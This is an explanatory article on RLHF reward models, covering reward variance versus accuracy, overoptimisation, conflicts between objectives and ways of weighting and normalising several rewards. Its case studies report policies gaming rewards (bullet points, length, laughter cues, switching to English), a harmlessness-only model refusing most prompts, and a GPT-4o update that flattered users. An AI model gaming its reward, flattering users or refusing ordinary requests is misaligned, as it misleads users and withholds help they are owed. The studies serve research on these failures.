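Multiplying every score by 50 would fix the song example, and developers commonly put reward models on the same scale before comparing them. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, rescales the scores for each prompt separately, although Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO. Rescaling all the scores together doesn't help if a musicality model clearly separates professional recordings from noise but gives all the policy's songs nearly the same score. Whether the scores are too close together therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

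### An experiment with seven rewards

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using ArmoRM, the 19-score reward model, as a stand-in for people's true preferences. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's choices, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by other models. They made a sixth reward model by reducing the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, and also trained a policy on ArmoRM directly. They put all seven rewards on a common scale.

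| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version of ArmoRM improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The correlation with accuracy is negative partly because the researchers included the squeezed model, which they built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

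Among the five ordinary reward models, those with lower variance on the policy's outputs are also less accurate on them, so comparing these models can't show which of the two matters. Comparing them with ArmoRM, which provides the true reward, is more informative. For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. Policies trained on accurate models also reached a given level of true reward with less KL divergence. In this experiment, higher variance sped up early progress, and accuracy allowed progress to continue.

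High reward variance can't make up for poor accuracy. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance every time, and its own scores rose the most during training. But it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward.

Spread doesn't matter for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. There, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

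### Errors that help

Some errors can even speed up training. Imagine that an excellent song has a true quality of 1, a decent one 0.8 and every other song −1. The policy produces the decent song 10% of the time and the excellent one 0.1% of the time, so its average is about −0.82. In the simplest version of the theory, training pushes the policy towards each song with a strength of

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \text{average reward}\big).$$

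This is $0.1 \times 1.62 \approx 0.16$ for the decent song and $0.001 \times 1.82 \approx 0.002$ for the excellent one. The policy soon produces the decent song almost every time, so the scores it receives hardly vary and progress stalls. A reward model that wrongly scored the decent song −1 would avoid this problem, even though the mistake would lower its validation accuracy.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent output is rare enough. It also reports a similar problem in experiments where Qwen3-1.7B had to follow two formatting rules at once. When the model started out much better at one rule, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that followed both rules could teach it both.

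The same study tests a version of accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to do harm. A misordered pair doesn't count as an error if the worse output still scores below the policy's average, because training won't favour that output anyway. Across 13 reward models and four small policies, this measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so harmless errors explain only a small part of the mismatch between accuracy and the gain.

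### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

Validation accuracy is usually measured on old data, often written by other models, but during RLHF the reward model scores the policy's current outputs. In the Pythia experiment, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the five ordinary models on UltraFeedback pairs (76.2%) and the least accurate on the policy's outputs (58.7%). Disagreement between annotators can't explain the gap, because ArmoRM supplied all the labels. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern were poor at improving the policy and tended to cause overoptimisation.

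Mixing the two kinds of data lowered accuracy only slightly. The model trained on half of each scored 75.8% on UltraFeedback and 64.0% on the policy's outputs, each within about two points of the best score among the five models.

A reward model may also work poorly if it and the policy were built from different models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) used 17 reward models to train policies from Tulu 3, an open language model. The policies did much worse when the reward model was built on a different branch of the model family, or was trained on different prompts from those used in RLHF. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. The paper therefore advises developers to apply the recipe for a high-scoring reward model to their own model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

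Humour offers a more extreme example. Larson trained a scorer on the *New Yorker* caption ratings, and it learned to rank captions from contests it had not seen. But on conversational replies, its rankings correlated negatively with the humour reward, which came from a model that predicted laughter. The correlation alone doesn't show which of the two was wrong. In an exploratory review, Larson preferred the laughter model's choices, though this was one person's taste, and often neither reply was funny. Larson left the caption scorer out of training.

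A reward model's accuracy on the policy's outputs can also fall as training changes those outputs. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) call such a reward model "stale" in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. A developer can check for this by sampling new pairs of outputs from the policy at intervals, asking people to judge them and measuring accuracy again. With 500 pairs each time, a fall from 70% to 60% would be clear, but a fall from 70% to 67% could easily be chance. If accuracy is heading towards 50%, the developer can stop training or retrain the reward model on the new pairs.

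### Overoptimisation

Training pushes the policy toward outputs that score highly, including those that the reward model overrates. Suppose a musicality model overrates any song with a choir, and one validation song in 200 has a choir. Only about 1% of the validation pairs include such a song, so correcting the error could raise accuracy by at most about one point, even though the policy can add a choir to every song.

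In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy in separate runs with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within a point of each other on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of conversation, science, coding and following instructions, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

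The researchers suspected that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. In one of their illustrations, a person says a presentation went terribly, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. Gemini 3 Pro compared the judges' reasoning with reference explanations. On one benchmark, the reasoning didn't match for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

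Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues tested, plain accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's final performance. Counting a verdict as correct only if its reasoning also matched raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. The improvement is probably exaggerated, because there were only a few reward models and their accuracies on one of the benchmarks all fell between about 73% and 76%, which left little variation for accuracy to explain. Qwen3-14B was also an exception. Training it on verdicts alone raised its share of mismatched reasoning from 40% to 47% on that benchmark, yet the resulting policy did slightly better, averaging 59.4 instead of 59.1.

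Policies also commonly exploit answer length. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length was much more stable.

### Story judges that reason

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, from October 2026, studies overoptimisation in creative writing. It compares judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that only name the better story. All the models are Qwen3 models, with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and policies of 0.6 to 8 billion.

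A 32-billion-parameter model, rather than people, judged the policies' stories. The researchers had trained this reference judge on 21,000 of Fein and colleagues' Reddit story pairs, and it agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained the smaller judges on the reference judge's labels for about 22,000 other pairs. During policy training, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, a small judge chose between them, and DPO updated the policy. Every ten steps, the researchers saved some of the policy's stories for the reference judge to compare, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

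At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the answer-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy reached a higher peak rating when trained with an answer-only judge. The average difference across all eight was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale.

Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. One policy with 4 billion parameters, whose judge agreed with the reference on roughly 83% of story pairs, rose to 803 and then fell to 501. An untrained version of the same judge agreed on only 60% but produced a policy rated 542 at the same step. The more accurate judge had led to a higher peak, so stopping training earlier would have kept its advantage.

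One judge agreed with the reference judge 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

This is good evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs can rank judges in the wrong order, but weak evidence that reasoning is harmful. The reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning and the others on labelled answers, so the training method could explain the difference. The reference judge gave answers without reasoning, and may have shared preferences with the small judges that did the same. When a different language model compared stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from answer-only training in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference.

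The reference judge may also have rewarded flawed writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line. A reader who saw several of them would probably have rated them much lower.

### Testing a humour reward for weaknesses

Developers can look for errors in a reward before a policy exploits them. In the conversational-humour study, Larson altered replies and rescored them to see whether nonsense or superficial cues could be rewarded. These tests exposed several weaknesses, but there was no sign that the trained policy had learned to exploit them.

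Adding laughter to the end of a reply typically raised the predicted chance of laughter several hundredfold, whether or not the reply was funny. Removing laughter from the policy's replies before scoring only partly solved the problem, because the conversation partner's laughter also affected the score. Removing it from both speakers' text, as Larson did for the final run, helped more. With this change, nine of the 14 laughter-like additions Larson tested had no noticeable effect, one had a reduced effect and four still worked.

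Larson also tried a reward for replies that were surprising but made sense. It accepted 13 of 50 replies whose words had been shuffled, and 12 of 50 witty ones. A fluency check separated the shuffled replies from real ones perfectly, but a check on a reward also has to pass good outputs. A later reward that combined the two checks rejected some witty replies and failed other tests, so Larson abandoned it.

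### How well does accuracy predict the result?

A reward model's accuracy is a good predictor of its best-of-n performance. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on their benchmark, which consists mostly of picking the one correct response out of four. They then had each reward model choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 on tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other skills. The benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the chosen answers at 0.87.

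For RLHF, the benchmark was mainly useful for identifying reward models that were too weak. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 across nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised this average to about 60, as long as they suited the policy and prompts, so extra accuracy in that range made little difference. However, most of these tests have correct answers, so they could miss improvements in style or taste.

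An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), found a stronger relationship by using people's votes both to test reward models and to rate the policies they trained. It used nine reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and users of Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. Accuracy at predicting earlier votes on the same site best predicted the new ratings, and the benchmark's best correlations were around 0.8. Scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the ratings. Four of the nine reward models produced a policy that users liked no better than the original model.

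Two features of this experiment made accuracy more likely to predict policy quality. The validation labels and the final ratings came from the same kind of user. The researchers also trained the policies with DPO on responses that the original model had already written, so the reward models never scored outputs that training had changed. Best-of-n also scores only the original model's responses, which may be why accuracy predicts its results so well.

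Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared reward models trained on human judgements with ones trained on a language model's judgements. They tested both kinds on held-out human judgements, and other people then rated the policies trained with each.

| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, AI labels | Policy result, human labels | Policy result, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% wins | 71% wins |
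| Helpful replies | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% wins | 63% wins |
| Harmless replies | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% harmless | 88% harmless |

For summaries and helpful replies, the two kinds of policy were about equally good, despite accuracy gaps of five and eight points. Gaps of this size are hard to detect in the final policy. If training raised both scores equally, the gain formula would predict that policies trained with AI labels beat the starting policy about 70% of the time on summaries and 60% on helpful replies, close to the 71% and 63% that the researchers measured.

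For harmless replies, the less accurate reward model trained a clearly safer policy. Part of the reason may be that the validation labels recorded which of two replies was safer, while the final raters judged whether each reply was harmful on its own. The reward model trained on AI labels was worse at predicting the comparisons, but it wasn't necessarily worse at training a policy to give replies that raters would judge harmless.

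## Why does optimising one aspect make another worse?

Training on one aspect makes another worse when the outputs that score high on the first tend to be poor on the second. If a policy's most relevant answers are usually its shortest, training on relevance will make its answers shorter and therefore less complete. This can happen even if the relevance model scores every answer correctly.

### The covariance result

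Take a single prompt, and let $r_1(y)$ be the relevance reward of an answer $y$ and $q_2(y)$ its true completeness. If relevance is the only reward and has a weight of 1, the exact solution of the RLHF objective is

$$\pi_\eta(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\eta r_1(y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,e^{\eta r_1(y')}}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the starting policy and $\eta = 1/\beta$, so a weaker KL penalty means a larger $\eta$. Differentiating gives

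$$\frac{d\pi_\eta(y)}{d\eta} = \pi_\eta(y)\,\big(r_1(y) - \mathbb{E}_\eta[r_1]\big).$$

An answer gains probability if its reward is above the policy's current average and loses probability if it is below. To find the effect on completeness, multiply both sides by $q_2(y)$ and add up over all the answers:

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[q_2] = \mathbb{E}_\eta[r_1 q_2] - \mathbb{E}_\eta[r_1]\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[q_2] = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(r_1, q_2).$$

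Average completeness therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the relevance reward and completeness across the policy's current answers. This covariance is negative, and completeness falls, if answers with above-average relevance tend to have below-average completeness.

Suppose a policy gives a short, a medium and a long answer equally often:

| Answer | Relevance reward | Completeness | Probability at $\eta = 0$ | Probability at $\eta = 1$ |
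|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | −1 | 33% | 67% |
| Medium | 0 | 0.5 | 33% | 24% |
| Long | −1 | 1 | 33% | 9% |

The covariance between relevance and completeness starts at −0.67. By $\eta = 1$, average relevance has risen from 0 to 0.58 and average completeness has fallen from 0.17 to about −0.45. The covariance is still −0.49, so weakening the KL penalty further would lower average completeness even more.

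A developer can estimate the covariance before training by sampling several outputs for each prompt and asking people to judge them on the second aspect. The calculation has to compare outputs for the same prompt. Answers to easy prompts tend to be both more relevant and more complete than answers to hard ones, so pooling all the answers could give a positive covariance even if the two aspects conflict on every prompt.

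### Adding a reward for the second aspect

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive the same law for a small training step on any combination of rewards. If the completeness model's reward is $r_2$ and the weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$, completeness changes at the rate

$$w_1\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, q_2) + w_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_2, q_2).$$

The first term is the side effect of training on relevance, and the second is the effect of rewarding completeness directly. Suppose the weights are equal, both rewards and true completeness have a standard deviation of 1, and the relevance reward has a correlation of −0.3 with true completeness. To keep completeness from falling, the completeness reward then needs a correlation of at least 0.3 with true completeness. By the arcsine formula, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 60%, so a completeness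 model with 57% accuracy would not be enough. If the relevance reward had twice the standard deviation, the completeness model would need an accuracy of about 70%.

### Does the law predict what happens in training?

Lu and Jiang tested the law on language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using two or three rewards at a time. In one experiment, the rewards were for helpfulness, conciseness and following explicit constraints in the prompt. Helpfulness had by far the smallest covariance with the combined reward, and this covariance was negative on 42% of prompts. The score for following constraints rose by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the helpfulness score fell by 0.04.

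The law failed to predict a much larger decline in news summaries, where coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. Coverage's covariance was negative on only 2% of prompts. Lu and Jiang point out that the law describes only one small step. The derivation also assumes that the probability of each output can be adjusted separately, but a neural network's outputs share parameters, so making one output more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

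The score for an aspect can also fall because reinforcement learning is unstable, even without other rewards. To check for this, Lu and Jiang trained a small model to solve mathematics problems with a reward for accuracy alone. Its accuracy ended 6 points below its peak, at 53.5%. When they added rewards for clarity and conciseness, accuracy ended 14 points below its peak, at 35.9%. Most of this larger decline therefore came from combining the rewards.

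The side effect in the formula can be negative because the two aspects really conflict or because the first reward model relies on a shortcut. The second aspect then gets worse if it has no effective reward of its own, or if another reward has a much larger scale and outweighs it.

### Real conflicts

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when someone asks for help with something dangerous. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model on a reward for helpfulness, a reward for harmlessness, or both:

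| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Both, balanced | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |

The policy trained only on harmlessness refused to answer most prompts. These scores come from the same reward models used for training, so they may exaggerate the changes, but refusing to answer is clearly harmless and unhelpful.

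To establish that a conflict is real, a developer needs people to judge outputs on both aspects and agree that the high-scoring ones are better on the first and worse on the second. The developer should also look for outputs that do well on both, by sampling many more or asking a skilled writer to produce some. If such outputs exist, the conflict comes from what the policy currently tends to write. For example, a four-token summary is rarely false, but a competent journalist can write a longer one that is both faithful and informative.

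### Shortcuts

Suppose the relevance model penalises long answers even when everything in them is relevant. Training on it will make answers shorter and less complete, but people won't find them more relevant, as they would if relevance and completeness really conflicted. If the model is using length as a shortcut, the negative covariance between relevance and completeness scores should also shrink or disappear among answers of similar length.

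In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a response with a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on this reward and fixed weights on helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, while the average score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4%. With a weight of 0.3, heart reactions rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

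Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% with no weight on hearts to 2.8% with the largest weight. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Response length changed by no more than 2%, so it can't explain the loss of helpfulness. The word "bye" can't explain much of it either, since over 97% of responses didn't contain it. A general tendency to close conversations could have reduced helpfulness more.

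### Aspects with no effective reward

If an aspect has no reward of its own, only the KL penalty and any helpful side effects of other rewards keep it from getting worse. When Wu and colleagues removed their relevance model, for example, their policy copied out long passages. Adding a reward model with near-chance accuracy helps little, because its scores barely covary with the quality they are meant to measure.

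The simplest way to test whether two aspects of quality unavoidably conflict is to add a reward for the unrewarded one and change nothing else. *MR-FLOWDPO* (Ziv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with a music generator. Training only on an automatic score for matching the text prompt raised that score from 0.33 to 0.38, but the rhythm became less steady, with the variation in tempo within a clip rising from 7.8 to 8.4 beats per minute. Adding a reward for audio quality brought the variation down only to 8.1. Adding a third reward, for how predictable the musical sequence was, reduced it to 6.0 and left the text score at 0.37. The three-reward generator was therefore better than the original on both text match and rhythm, so the earlier loss of rhythm didn't come from an unavoidable conflict between them.

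If an aspect already has a reward model, accuracy near 50% on the policy's current outputs means that the aspect is effectively unprotected.

Variety is particularly easy to lose because a reward model that scores outputs one at a time can't measure it. In *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models*, Han, Mubarak and colleagues (2025) conclude from published comparisons that optimising a reward can make a model's outputs for the same prompt less diverse.

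### Rewards on different scales

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out how strongly a reward with widely varying scores dominates training with GRPO, which adds up the rewards and then rescales the total. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward $i$ and the final training signal is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots + \sigma_K^2}},$$

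where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second reward. Rescaling the total doesn't help, because it shrinks both rewards by the same factor. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards in which one accounts for 91% of the total variance.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. For a Llama model, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The readability formula penalises difficult Japanese words, and the model eventually avoided them by writing in English. GPT-4o-mini chose the trained model's translations over the starting model's in only 35.6% of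 cases.

A developer can test whether differences in reward scale cause the problem by measuring how much each weighted reward varies among outputs for the same prompt, putting the rewards on a common scale, and training again. When Ichihara and colleagues did this, accuracy rose slightly to 0.66, readability rose to 0.69, and GPT-4o-mini preferred the new translations in 68.8% of cases. The policy could still exploit the readability formula, but the extra reward no longer outweighed the loss in accuracy.

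### Music that people prefer but that fits the prompt no better

Ziv and colleagues also asked people to judge their music on several aspects. They trained two generators, one with 400 million parameters and one with a billion, on all three automatic rewards. For DPO, they used only pairs in which the chosen clip beat the rejected one on every reward. Annotators then compared each trained generator with its own starting model on 100 prompts, with five annotators per pair. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

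| Judgement | 400 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 25.0 ± 12.0 | 16.7 ± 10.0 |
| Audio quality | 12.5 ± 12.4 | 43.3 ± 10.5 |
| Musicality | 20.4 ± 12.3 | 17.0 ± 10.3 |
| Match to the text | 24.1 ± 11.6 | 1.9 ± 9.3 |

People preferred the music from both trained generators, but only the smaller one clearly improved at matching the text. Ziv and colleagues had expected this because the larger starting model already followed prompts well. The larger generator's match to the text may have improved or worsened by several points, so the result isn't evidence of harm. It does show that overall preference can increase almost entirely because of aspects other than matching the text.

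The automatic text score would have been a poor substitute for these judgements. Ziv and colleagues drew the 100 prompts from a public collection. On that collection, the smaller generator's text score fell from 0.29 to 0.28, although people thought its music matched the prompts better than before.

### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

The best-known case of one reward weakening another is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

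OpenAI's usual tests didn't catch the problem. The update did well on most offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The user trial was a particularly weak check because it favoured the same agreeable behaviour as the new reward.

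A thumbs-up, like any overall verdict, doesn't show what the user liked, whereas an aspect reward model learns from answers to a narrower question, so the developer has a better chance of noticing what it rewards. OpenAI's update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effects of these changes. Meta's test varied only the weight on heart reactions, so it is better evidence that rewarding users' approval can reduce helpfulness.

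Narrower aspects can still cause similar problems. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training also made models more sycophantic, even though the instructions for rewriting responses to be warmer were to keep every factual detail the same. If the rewrites followed those instructions, they were no less accurate than the originals, so the harm probably came from how the models generalised, which a covariance calculated on the training data would have missed.

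### When every aspect improves

Aspects with a positive covariance can improve together. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence from people. The researchers trained reward models for empathy, safety, active listening, trust, patient autonomy and support for self-motivated change, with validation accuracies from 81% to 93%. GPT-5 provided the labels by playing patients based on real people's survey responses. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on all six aspects.

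Six licensed clinicians compared the trained model's responses to 100 patient questions with the starting model's, without knowing which model wrote each response. They preferred the trained model on all six aspects and overall, though by a smaller margin on safety. Crowdworkers who compared responses to 200 questions also preferred it on every aspect. These may not be six separate improvements, because each clinician judged all the aspects of a pair together, and a generally better response could have won on all of them. The training labels for active listening also overlapped heavily with those for other aspects.

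Beikzadeh and colleagues also trained a version on empathy alone and had GPT-5 judge seven models in pairwise comparisons. The empathy-only model won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy and 47.8% on safety, while a model trained on both aspects won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. The starting model ranked below the empathy-only model on safety, so training on empathy alone did not reduce safety, but it improved it less than training on both aspects did.

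Even when two aspects have a positive covariance, training on both usually means a smaller gain on each. Suppose two rewards follow bell curves with the same spread and have a correlation of $c$. If the developer weights them equally and keeps the KL divergence fixed, each rises by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

times as much as it would if trained alone. For $c = 0.3$, that is 81%. This could explain why Meta's helpfulness score fell even though heart reactions and helpfulness were positively correlated. Han, Chen and colleagues compared the new versions with one trained only on helpfulness and safety, so a smaller gain in helpfulness would show up as a loss.

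A policy can also improve on conflicting aspects at once if it starts far from the best available trade-offs. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no achievable policy does better on one aspect without doing worse on another. The starting model used by Li, Zhang and colleagues was evidently not Pareto-optimal, since balanced training raised both its helpfulness and harmlessness.

The covariance result explains how such gains can later reverse. If we add a garbled answer to the earlier example, scoring −3 on both relevance and completeness, and make all four answers equally likely initially, the covariance becomes positive because the garbled answer is the worst on both aspects. Training on relevance then raises average completeness from −0.63 to −0.35 at about $\eta = 0.5$, mainly by making the garbled answer rarer. After that, the policy gains relevance mostly by replacing long answers with short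 ones, and average completeness falls to −0.66 by $\eta = 1.5$, below its starting value.

Whether aspects improve together also depends on the model. Lu and Jiang tried ten ways of combining rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness on each of three small models. Accuracy fell well below its peak in 18 of the 20 runs on the two Qwen2.5 models, but in only one of the ten runs on the Qwen3 model. That run used a plain weighted sum.

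## How should several aspect reward models be combined?

Adding a weak reward model to a strong one can make the combined score worse than the strong model's score alone. Suppose listeners care equally about a song's lyric accuracy and its musicality, and the two qualities are independent. The lyric-accuracy model orders 78% of pairs correctly and the musicality model orders 57% correctly. The arcsine formula gives correlations of about 0.77 and 0.22 between each model's score and the true quality it measures.

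Put every score and quality on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, and define overall quality as the sum of the two true qualities. If the weights on the two scores are $w_1$ and $w_2$, the combined score's correlation with overall quality is

$$\frac{0.77\,w_1 + 0.22\,w_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}}.$$

Equal weights give $0.99/2 \approx 0.49$. The lyric-accuracy model alone gives $0.77/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.54$, so ignoring the musicality model is better than counting it equally. The best weights are proportional to the correlations and give $\sqrt{0.77^2 + 0.22^2}/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.57$. At equal weight, the musicality model would need an accuracy above about 60% to be worth including.

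The best weights for overall quality do little for musicality. This table shows how much each true quality rises, in standard deviations, when training raises the combined score by one standard deviation:

| Weights | Correlation with overall quality | Rise in lyric accuracy | Rise in musicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Lyric accuracy only | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Proportional to the correlations | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.06 |

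Even a small conflict between the aspects can then make the songs less musical. If the lyric-accuracy score had a −0.1 correlation with true musicality, the covariance result implies that musicality would rise by 0.08 with equal weights but fall by 0.04 with proportional ones. Giving a weak model less weight therefore leaves its aspect less protected. A better musicality model would remove this dilemma, but changing the weights can't.

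If the aspects are independent but differ in importance, the best weight for each is its importance multiplied by its reward model's correlation. The developer should first correct the correlation for annotator error, so that noisy validation labels don't lower an aspect's weight.

### Estimating reliability from the spread of ratings

Measuring these correlations takes human judgements on every aspect. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a shortcut for safety rules. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate the responses in about 70,000 pairs on ten rules, such as avoiding discrimination, using a scale from 0 to 1. They calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at predicting which response people preferred, with a correlation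 of −0.93 between entropy and accuracy.

ENCORE therefore gives a rule with entropy $H_k$ the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is normally 2. A rule whose entropy is lower by 1 gets about 1.65 times the weight.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to score all ten rules and tested it on the safety tasks in RewardBench. It ranked 88.5% of pairs correctly with ENCORE's weights, 85.5% with equal weights and 86.0% when a small neural network set the weights. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. The researchers measured only the reward model's accuracy and didn't train a policy.

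The finding may not extend beyond safety. *ENCORE* (2025), an extended version of the paper, reports the same pattern with a smaller rating model and with 20 rules, but all the rules are about safety. Most responses probably obey most safety rules, so a good rater will often give the same high rating. Songs differ much more in musicality, so a good musicality model should give widely spread scores. A model that gave every song 0.7 would be useless, but it would have zero entropy and so receive the largest possible weight. Li, Chen and colleagues think a capable language model would rarely give constant ratings.

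Their mathematical argument doesn't settle the matter either, because they define a "maximally entropic" rule as one that doesn't rate the better response higher. The argument therefore proves that uninformative rules deserve little weight, but not that widely spread ratings are uninformative. A developer who already has held-out judgements on each aspect should base the weights on accuracy instead of entropy.

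### Putting the rewards on one scale

Weights have their intended effect only if the scores they multiply have similar spreads, as Ichihara and colleagues showed for GRPO. Adding up the rewards before normalising them also discards information, as Liu, Dong and colleagues point out in *GDPO*, which Nvidia published in January 2026. Suppose each group has two outputs, scored by two pass–fail rewards. In one group, the first output fails both tests and the second passes one, so the totals are (0, 1). In another group, the first output fails both and the second passes both, so the totals are (0, 2). GRPO subtracts each group's average total and divides by its standard deviation, which turns both groups into (−0.71, 0.71). The policy therefore learns no more from passing two tests than from passing one.

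GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding:

$$A(y) = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_k(y) - \text{group average of } r_k}{\text{group standard deviation of } r_k}.$$

The first group still becomes (−0.71, 0.71), but the second becomes (−1.41, 1.41). A final step rescales the whole batch so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards. Ichihara and colleagues had already normalised rewards separately in 2025, without this rescaling.

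Liu, Dong and colleagues first compared the two methods on calling software tools. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and used the required format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. They also trained a DeepSeek model of the same size to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. On AIME competition problems, GDPO reached 29.4% accuracy and exceeded the limit in 6.5% of answers, while GRPO reached 23.1% and exceeded it in 10.8%. The original model scored 29.8% but exceeded the limit in 91.5% of answers, so GDPO made the answers much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO's advantage was smaller, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five mathematics benchmarks.

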